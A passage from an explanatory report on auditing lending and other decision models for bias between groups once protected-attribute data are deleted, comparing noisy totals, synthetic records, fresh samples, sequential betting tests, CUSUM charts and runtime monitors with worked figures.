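|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 14 points | 11 points |

For the lender's two groups of 1,000, the noise is negligible. It adds a standard deviation of 0.4 points to a gap that already has a margin of error of about 4 points. In groups of fewer than about 33 people, the noise exceeds the chance error. The smallest groups, such as disabled women in group B, therefore get the worst measurements. The lender cannot safely reduce the noise for them, because small counts are also the most likely to expose someone.

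The lender also has to decide in March which comparisons it will want later. Suppose it stores ten overlapping breakdowns, by ethnicity, religion, disability and combinations of these, and each applicant appears in all ten. If it divides the budget of 0.5 equally, each breakdown gets 0.05, and the noise on every count rises to about 28 people.

### How noisy totals performed in simulated audits

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models. One predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70% of the records and used the rest (7,750 people in Georgia and 66,525 in New York) to audit it for racial gaps. They then repeated the audits with poorer data.

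The study compared three forms of access. In one, the auditor received only totals of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. In another, the auditor had individual records and the model's predictions. In the third, the auditor had individual records but no predictions, and had to train a copy of the model.

Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also created versions with large ones by assigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group. For these versions, the table gives the share of results from noisy totals that fell within the 95% confidence interval of the full audit without noise:

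| Model and people in the audit | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, all 7,750 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Reoffending, 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Reoffending, 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |
| Insurance, all 66,525 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance, 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Insurance, 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% |

Much of the shortfall in the smaller audits comes from chance error. In the insurance case, doubling the budget from 0.5 to 1 barely helped the audit of 5,000 people, because the full audit was 13 times as large and so had a narrower interval.

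A result can fall outside that interval and still correctly show the auditor whether a gap exists and which group it harms. By that looser standard, Zaccour and colleagues found totals reliable with a budget of about 0.5 for 1,000 people and 0.05 for more than 5,000. The lender, with 2,000 applicants, could use a budget of 0.5 and still notice a 15-point gap. No budget would let it distinguish a 2-point gap from a 6-point gap, because it could not do so even without noise.

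Real individual records also worked well if they were complete and there were enough of them. With samples of 1,000 people, more than 10% of audits of a true 7-point gap pointed to the wrong group, and with samples of 500, 25% did. Auditors who had to train a copy of the model did about as well as the others when their test sets were the same size, but they needed more records in total.

Removing columns to make real records harder to identify was riskier. When auditors ran the insurance model on records that lacked two or three of its 18 inputs, the results became unreliable, even though the missing inputs were the least important ones.

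### Gaps that disappear in synthetic records

Zaccour and colleagues also trained four generators on 7,500 real records from Georgia and 20,000 from New York, and produced 100 synthetic samples with each. In the versions of the data with large gaps, essentially none of the synthetic results fell within the interval of the full audit. Records from PrivBayes, a generator that uses differential privacy, always showed near-equality, whatever the true gap. Records from the other three distinguished large gaps from small ones but understated them. Those three generators add no privacy noise, so noise cannot be the only cause of the errors. The large gaps were artificial, and a generator might preserve more of a natural gap. However, the synthetic records also performed poorly on most measures when the researchers left the race labels unchanged.

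Yuan and Wang (2025) are more optimistic. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, they propose that an auditor generate synthetic records as soon as the real ones arrive, discard the originals and test all later models on the synthetic records. This is very close to what the lender wants to do.

They tested it with a budget of 1 on three public datasets, using models that predict high income (Adult, about 30,000 people from the 1994 US census), reoffending (COMPAS, about 7,000 people) and hospital readmission (Diabetes, about 100,000 people). They compared women with men on six measures of fairness and averaged the results from 100 synthetic files. The average error stayed below 10 percentage points in every experiment, so they conclude that synthetic data generally preserves fairness properties with reasonable accuracy.

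That conclusion is too favorable. The table compares their average error with that of an auditor who always reports a gap of zero without looking at any data. It also gives the gap in the share of positive predictions, which corresponds to the lender's approval-rate gap. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | True gap in positive predictions | Gap in synthetic records | Average error, six measures | Average error if always reporting zero |
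|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 17.2 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 13.1 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The synthetic records were only slightly better than no records. For two of the Adult models, they almost completely hid a gap of more than 17 points. They can also exaggerate a gap, as in the COMPAS data, where a true-positive-rate gap of 1.8 points appeared as 8.3 points.

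### Why the generator loses the gap

MST, the generator that Yuan and Wang used, keeps noisy counts for each column and for some pairs of columns. It chooses strongly associated pairs that connect all the columns in a tree. If the tree does not join two columns directly, the synthetic data preserve the relation between them only to the extent that it runs through the columns in between.

Suppose 80% of the lender's group A and 30% of its group B live in the north of the city, and the rest live in the south. In the north, 90% of group A and 74% of group B have steady incomes. In the south, 70% of group A and 54% of group B do. Overall, 86% of group A and 60% of group B have steady incomes. A new model that approves 70% of steady earners and 40% of everyone else would approve 65.8% of group A and 58% of group B, a gap of 7.8 points.

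Now suppose the generator keeps the links between ethnicity and district and between district and income, but not the link between ethnicity and income. It gives both groups the same share of steady earners within each district, about 86% in the north and about 58% in the south. In the synthetic file, 80% of group A and 66% of group B have steady incomes. The new model's gap is 4.2 points, so almost half the gap has disappeared even though no privacy noise was added.

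An auditor can tell the generator which relations to keep. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues preserved the joint counts of group, true outcome and the model's prediction, together with 12 randomly chosen pairs of columns. With a budget of 10, their synthetic records gave much better estimates than a common alternative, inventing test cases without knowing the real population. The estimates were less accurate with smaller budgets.

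But a count of predictions by group is itself a stored total. The synthetic records were reliable because they reproduced information about the existing model that the auditor could have read from a table. The lender cannot preserve the predictions of a future model, so it has to hope that the generator keeps whichever relations among income, district, credit history and ethnicity that model will use.

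The loss is also unequal across groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested several generators on nearly 490,000 US survey records, with about ten times as many White people as Black people. For each pair of columns, it measured the share of synthetic records that would have to change category to match the real table. With the MST generator and no privacy noise, this share averaged 7.6% for White men and 16.4% for Black women. A more flexible generator with a budget of 1 reduced these figures to 2.9% and 8.8%, but a gap remained.

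Fitting a separate MST generator to each group reduced the mismatch for Black women to 6.3% without noise, but it was still 15.4% with a privacy budget of 1. A shared generator tends to fit the majority, so it represents a small group poorly, while a separate generator has fewer records to outweigh the noise. A lender that mainly wants to protect a minority from bias would therefore have the least accurate synthetic records for that minority.

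### What each can answer later

Totals are good evidence about past decisions. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only group totals to investigate the tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the results were used as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. The lender's March totals could help it defend its March decisions, and they give it a baseline for any later test.

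The lender cannot use the stored statistics to assess October's applicants or a new model, because both require people whose group has been newly recorded. A more detailed table, with approvals by group and type of income, would let the lender keep forecasting the effect of a change in incomes after deleting the data.

Synthetic records can at least go through the new model, but they still reflect the applicants from March. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the error in the measured gap can be as large as the distance between the test population and the real one. For example, if a tenth of applicants have changed, the gap could be wrong by 10 points. They also trained a model to predict income in California and measured its gap between the sexes using people from other states. The true gap was 1 point, and the average error was about 13 points.

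The lender could try to avoid the generator's errors by keeping the real applications and randomising only the ethnicity column. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues test a version of this method that randomises every column. With two groups and a budget of 0.5, the lender would keep each ethnicity entry with a probability of 62% and otherwise switch it to the other group. Because the lender knows this probability, it can correct the gap for the switched entries. It can also run any new model on the real applications.

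However, the correction raises the margin of error from about 4 points to 18. With a budget of 3, the margin would be only about 5 points, but 95% of the entries would be correct, so the lender would have kept something very close to the list it was supposed to delete. Even the entries in the noisier column would be linked to named applicants, so the column would probably still be special-category data.

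### Synthetic data and the last-resort rule

The EU AI Act allows the use of real ethnicity data only where synthetic or anonymised data would not work "effectively", so having stored statistics or synthetic records can weaken a lender's case for collecting ethnicity again. If the lender only needs to know how its old model treated the March applicants, the stored totals are enough and it cannot justify new data. But those totals cannot show how the model treats October's applicants, so this rule would not stop the lender from collecting new data to find out.

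Synthetic records are harder to judge, because they always produce some figure for a new model. The word "effectively" should decide the matter. The lender cannot detect bias effectively with a file in which a 19-point gap looks like 1 point, so it should not have to rely on that file. In March, while it still has the real records, the lender can run several models on the real and synthetic files and record how far the gaps differ. If the synthetic file misses most of the first model's 15-point gap, the lender has a strong reason to collect real data for the next update. A good match would be a weaker reason to rely on the synthetic file, since the next model may depend on relations that none of the March models used.

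Making the synthetic file uses real ethnicity data, so the lender has to justify it as strictly necessary. The totals are simply the result of the March test, but a file for models the lender may build years later is harder to justify, especially if it is unlikely to reveal their gaps.

The rule also gives companies an incentive to test with data that hides disparities. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can hand over poor data, claim to be transparent and leave its disparities hidden. A lender that does not want to find a gap could test synthetic records, report near-equality and say that the law required it to prefer them. A supervisor should therefore ask for the March comparison before accepting such a result. A large gap in the synthetic records is a reason to test real applicants, but the COMPAS figures show that it does not prove a gap exists among them.

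## Can small fresh samples be tested and then deleted?

A lender that has deleted its ethnicity data can ask new applicants for theirs, test the model on them and then delete the answers. This works well for detecting an 8-point gap between two large groups. To detect a 2-point gap, or a gap affecting a very small minority, the lender would have to ask tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Repeated testing also produces false alarms unless the lender uses a statistical test designed for it. Some of these tests let the lender carry evidence from one sample to the next as a few numbers, without keeping anyone's answer.

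### One round and its cost

In October the lender draws a random sample of people who have applied since the last test and asks them for their ethnicity. It calculates the gap in approval rates and compares it with a limit it set beforehand. Then it deletes the answers, keeps the totals and waits for the next round. (Article 4a probably permits another round if the lender has a new reason to suspect bias.)

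The number of answers it needs from each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists. For rates of 60% and 52%, the lender needs about 600 people per group. For 60% and 58%, it needs about 9,500, because a gap a quarter of the size takes about sixteen times as many people.

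Those figures are for distinguishing a gap from zero. Our lender accepted a gap of 2 points in March, so in October it wants to know whether the gap has grown beyond 2 points. If the true gap is now 8 points, it needs about 1,070 people per group to detect the increase.

Many people will not answer, so if 30% do, the lender must ask 2,000 people in each group to get 600 answers. If group B is a small minority, the lender must ask even more people, because it has no record of who belongs to group B and can find its members only by asking everyone. The table assumes a 30% response rate in both groups and a test against zero.

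| Group B's share of applicants | People to ask, 8-point gap | People to ask, 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 63,000 |
| 10% | 11,300 | 177,000 |
| 1% | 103,000 | 1.6 million |

When group B makes up a tenth of applicants, the lender needs only about 340 answers from it, because the many answers from group A let the lender estimate A's rate almost exactly. But it collects about 3,050 answers from A in the process. A lender with 20,000 applicants a year could find an 8-point gap for a group of this size within a year. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, it would need more than five years. Larger samples do not reduce the bias that arises when willingness to answer depends on both group and decision.

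Finding no gap in a small sample is weak evidence of fairness. In the synthetic patient data of *KAISEN*, the gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points but was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 patients with a given disease, too few to detect a gap below 33 points. A lender should therefore report both the result and the smallest gap its test could have detected.

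### Why repeating an ordinary test raises false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the model treats both groups equally. If the lender runs it every month on new people, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the lender instead adds each month's answers to the earlier ones and tests the total, the chance is lower, about 20%, but it keeps rising as long as the testing continues.

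The simplest fix is to make each test stricter than the one before. The lender could allow a false-alarm rate of 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous rate in each later round, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the fifth round, the limit would be 0.16%, which is so strict that the lender would miss most gaps.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compares a sequential test, which an auditor may check after every new observation, with repeating an ordinary test, either without correction or with ever stricter limits. The comparison used data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating the ordinary test without correction occasionally found a gap sooner than the sequential test, but only with a false-alarm rate of roughly 50%. Repeating it with ever stricter limits was usually slower than the sequential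 test.

### The betting test

Their test imagines a gambler who suspects that the model is unfair and bets on its decisions. The null hypothesis, the claim she bets against, is that both groups have the same approval rate. She starts with a wealth of 1. Before each round she chooses a stake λ, and then she learns the decisions for one applicant from group A and one from group B. Her wealth becomes

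new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (A's decision − B's decision)]

where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. With a fixed stake of 0.2, five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.15 |
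| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.38 |

The lender stops and reports a gap when wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which keeps false alarms below 5%. Reaching 20 from 1.38 would take another fifteen wins in a row.

If the groups have equal approval rates, wins and losses are equally likely and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, whatever stakes she chooses. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20 and stopped, their wealth alone would raise the average above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the lender checks it every day for years. This result is called Ville's inequality.

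The stake affects only how quickly the test finds a real gap. A negative stake bets that the model favours group B. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each round using the earlier results. For approval rates of 60% and 52%, the best fixed stake is about 0.16. A test that used this stake from the start would need about 470 pairs of applicants on average to find the gap, and nearly 700 to have an 80% chance of finding it. With the best stake for the first model's 15-point gap, the test would need only about 140 pairs on average. A real lender has to learn the best stake from the results, so it would need more applicants.

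The test can also allow for a gap of up to 2 points. The lender splits its starting wealth between two games, one betting that A is ahead by more than 2 points and the other that B is. It subtracts 0.02 from the difference in each round and reports a gap if either game multiplies its share by 40. With the best stake, detecting a true gap of 8 points would then take about 1,000 pairs on average.

The procedure includes an optional random step that suits research better than regulation. If the lender has checked everyone in the sample and its wealth is still below 20, it may draw a random number once and report a gap with probability wealth/20. A final wealth of 8 would give a 40% chance of reporting a gap. This step is mathematically valid and makes the test more powerful, but few lenders or courts would accept a finding of discrimination that depended on a random draw.

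The betting test also never concludes that a model is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that can, with one stopping point for compliance and another for violation. It compares how likely the data are under the best-fitting explanation with a gap above the tolerance and under the best-fitting one with a gap within it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 520 of 1,000 in group B get a loan, and the tolerance is 2 points. The data are then about 39 times as likely under the best explanation with a violation as under the best one without. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, however, the audits often used up their budget before reaching a conclusion. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also don't claim an exact limit on false alarms, so the betting test has the stronger guarantee.

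### When the population changes

The betting test's guarantee still holds when the population or the model changes. If a recession cuts approvals from 60% to 50% in both groups, the bets are still fair and a false alarm is no more likely than before. If a gap opens and stays open, the test will eventually detect it, but it may miss a gap that closes too soon.

Chugg and colleagues tested this with census data, switching from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds. Their test detected the change and stayed within its false-alarm limit, while the version of the ordinary test with ever stricter limits sometimes exceeded its false-alarm limit. They report the gap after the switch as about 1.0 in one place and 1.1 in another, although two rates cannot differ by more than 1. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how quickly the test would detect a gap of 8 points.

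A long fair period can delay the detection of later bias. With a fixed stake of 0.2 and equal approval rates of 60%, the gambler's wealth would typically shrink to less than 0.01 after 500 pairs, and she would have to win back that loss before she could reach 20. Adjusting the stake limits the loss, but wealth could still fall as low as 1/2,000 after 2,000 pairs. The paper's bound on the average waiting time counts from the start of the test and leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not guarantee a short delay after several years of fair decisions.

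The lender could restart the test each October with a wealth of 1. The 5% limit would then apply to each year separately, so the chance of a false alarm within ten years could reach 40%. If the lender also raised the stopping point to 200, that chance would stay below 5%, but finding a gap would take about 77% more people. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses such restarts in a monthly monitor for credit-risk models, though the monitor tracks the calibration of their scores, not gaps between groups.

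### Cumulative-sum charts

An older method deals with quiet periods directly. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up how far a measured gap exceeds its normal level, and returns to zero whenever the sum would become negative:

C = max(0, previous C + gap − normal gap − allowance)

The allowance stops small fluctuations from adding up. Suppose the lender's normal gap is 2 points, its allowance is 1 point and it raises an alarm when the sum reaches 10. Over four months it measures gaps of 3, 1, 8 and 9 points. The sum is 0 after each of the first two months, 5 after the third and 11 after the fourth, which triggers the alarm. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of good months doesn't delay a later alarm, and the chart reacts as quickly after five years as after one.

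A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, so its users look at the average time between false alarms and the delay between a real change and the alarm.

In July 2026 *KAISEN* reported a test of a monitoring chart on synthetic patients. The researchers simulated 16 diseases, with three randomly generated cohorts for each, making 48 runs. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. From the twentieth window, the model missed more of the sick patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The chart tracked the gap in error rates between these patients and the commercially insured. The researchers used three alarm levels, each a different multiple of the gap's normal variation.

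| Alarm level | Shifts found, of 48 | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms | Average delay in windows, if found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 | 59 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 40 | 27 | 21 | 2.5 |
| 8 times | 38 | 11 | 52 | 2.9 |

With monthly windows, the middle setting would give a false alarm roughly every 21 months. With a delay of 2.5 windows, the model would score about 3,000 patients before the alarm. The delays are also understated because they exclude shifts the chart never detected.

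At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. The second cohort had the noisiest gaps before the change, so the rule set the highest alarm level for the cohort where the shift was hardest to see. A lender that set its alarm level using data from a calm year could therefore get very different results after its applicants changed. Because it had deleted the old answers, it could not use them to recalculate the level and would need several new samples to establish a new baseline. *KAISEN* used eight windows to establish its baseline, a total of 9,600 patients whose insurance status was known.

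### Runtime monitors

A third kind of tool gives a running estimate of the gap. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) report an interval after every decision that should contain the true value. The interval can have a pointwise or a uniform guarantee. A 95% pointwise guarantee means that the interval has a 95% chance of being right at any one moment, though over a long period it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A 95% uniform guarantee means a 95% chance that the interval is right at every moment for as long as the monitor runs. A lender that wants to act whenever the interval excludes zero needs the uniform guarantee.

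This method needs a lot of data. By the paper's formulas, 1,000 pairs of applicants give an interval of about 9 points either way with the pointwise guarantee and 19 with the uniform one. The lender would need almost 6,000 pairs for the uniform interval around a gap of 8 points to exclude zero. The intervals are wide because the formulas allow for the worst possible variation. But the lender always has an estimate of the size of the gap, which the gambler's wealth does not provide.

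The monitors also need data on the relevant facts. In one lending simulation, the monitor received each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score, and it had to use a very cautious assumption about how long earlier events influence later ones. It would have needed about a trillion observations to reduce the error in its estimate of the approval-rate gap from 100 percentage points to 10.

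*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier monitor for populations that change because of the system's own decisions. It can track the difference between two groups' average credit scores as borrowers repay or default. But someone must specify how much each repayment or default changes the average, and a real lender may not know.

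No monitor can predict the long-run gap without assumptions about how the system changes. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) prove this in *Algorithmic Fairness* with a simple example. One process produces the same result forever, and another does so until some unknown date and then switches to the opposite. The two produce identical data until the switch, so no amount of earlier data is enough to tell them apart. This is a good reason to keep sampling even when earlier rounds were reassuring.

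### Deleting each answer after use

The betting test needs each answer only once. After the gambler has settled a bet, the next one depends on her wealth, her stake and a running sum she uses to set the stake. The lender could therefore keep those few numbers and delete the applicants' ethnicities, though Chugg and colleagues do not discuss deletion. A CUSUM chart needs its current sum, the normal gap and the alarm level. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* store 15 values for an approval-rate gap and 29 for a true-positive-rate gap, because they record how often each event occurred and discard the order.

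The test also works when the groups differ in size. Suppose nine applicants from group A answer before anyone from group B does. The lender needs to remember only the number of applicants, nine, and the number it approved, say five. If it refused the first applicant from B, it bets on the difference between 5/9 and 0, and a stake of 0.2 raises wealth by 11%.

But updating the numbers after every applicant would be a mistake. If wealth rises by a fifth after one approval and one refusal, anyone who knows the stake can infer that the approved applicant belonged to A and the refused one to B. A complete log of the gambler's wealth would therefore reveal the applicants' ethnicities, and ordinary computer backups might preserve it.

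The lender should therefore collect answers for a month, pair them in random order, run a separate bet on each pair in one batch, and save only the final numbers. It should not combine the pairs into one bet on the month's average approval rates. With an 8-point gap, that bet could raise wealth by only about 8% a month, so wealth would take more than three years to reach 20. With 100 pairs a month, separate bets at the best stake would take about five months.

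If the batches are large enough, the saved numbers are statistics about the model, much like the March totals. The lender would still hold real answers for up to a month at a time, during which they could be stolen or misused.

### What deletion after use gives up

The lender has to choose what to measure before it deletes the sample. If it tests approval rates and later decides it should have compared true-positive rates, it cannot run that comparison. It also cannot correct the result if it finds that a software error recorded some refusals as approvals.

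New subgroups raise the same problem. To learn about women in group B, the lender must run a separate game for them from the start. Chugg and colleagues show that an auditor can cover five groups with four games by comparing each group with the next. But each game must then reach 80 instead of 20, which takes nearly 50% more people for a given gap. If someone complains about the treatment of a sixth group, the lender must begin a new test for that group with no earlier data.

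Deleting the answers hurts outsiders most, because a regulator who sees a final wealth of 3 cannot check how the lender got there. The lender might have left out some applicants, chosen its stakes after seeing the answers or restarted the test after a run of bad results. Cryptography may help while the test is running. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes a protocol that lets an outside monitor learn only whether a system meets a formal specification. Someone would have to adapt it to a statistical test, and the outsider would have to take part from the beginning, since no protocol can recover deleted answers.

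The lender also cannot use the saved numbers to test a later model. It can let the betting test continue through an update, because the guarantee allows for changes in the model. But if wealth then reaches 20, the lender will not know whether the old model or the new one caused the gap, so restarting the test at each update gives a clearer result.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Repayment, unlike approval, takes years to observe. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* assumes for simplicity that a borrower repays or defaults immediately, but acknowledges that in practice this may happen later. A lender that asked applicants for their ethnicity in October and waited for repayments would have to keep the answers for years instead of deleting them after a short cycle.

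The lender could instead ask a sample of borrowers for their protected attributes just after their loans end in repayment or default. It could then use the answers in the test and delete them within weeks. Detecting the March difference in repayment, 93.3% against 89.7%, would take about 900 borrowers per group. But the result would describe decisions from several years ago, perhaps by a model the lender no longer uses. Missed payments in the first six months would give an earlier signal, but they may not predict default equally well in both groups.

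Neither method covers rejected applicants, so the true-positive rate remains an estimate. A hospital has less of this problem because it usually learns within weeks whether a patient developed a complication, whatever the model predicted.

### Who should collect the sample

The software company that provides a model has the heavier duty to monitor it but usually has no contact with the applicants. A lender that uses the model deals with the applicants, holds the decisions and probably has the wider legal permission, but it also has an interest in finding no gap. If the lender both collects the applicants' answers and deletes them, nobody else can check either step.

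A regulator would be more credible. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* proposes runtime monitors as neutral, third-party watchdogs because they can be used without knowing how a model works. A regulator could also sample across many small lenders, none of which has enough applicants from a minority to test alone. But that would measure the gap across the whole market, and the average could hide a single unfair lender. Some people who would tell a research centre their ethnicity may also refuse to tell the state.

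A national statistics office could avoid the response problem where it already holds the attribute. Statistics Netherlands did something close to this for the student-grant audit. The lender would send its decisions to the office, which would link them to its own records, return the totals for each group and delete the link. The lender would not need to ask people their ethnicity or hold a new list of ethnicities. But the office needs legal authority to do the work, and the people concerned would have no say in it. The method would also not work for ethnicity in countries that do not record it, such as France and Germany.

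Where no such records exist, it is probably best for the lender to supply the decisions and for an independent body to ask applicants about their protected attributes, run the test and delete the answers. That body should set the measure, the tolerance and the stopping point before collecting any answers, because nobody can redo the analysis once the answers are deleted.
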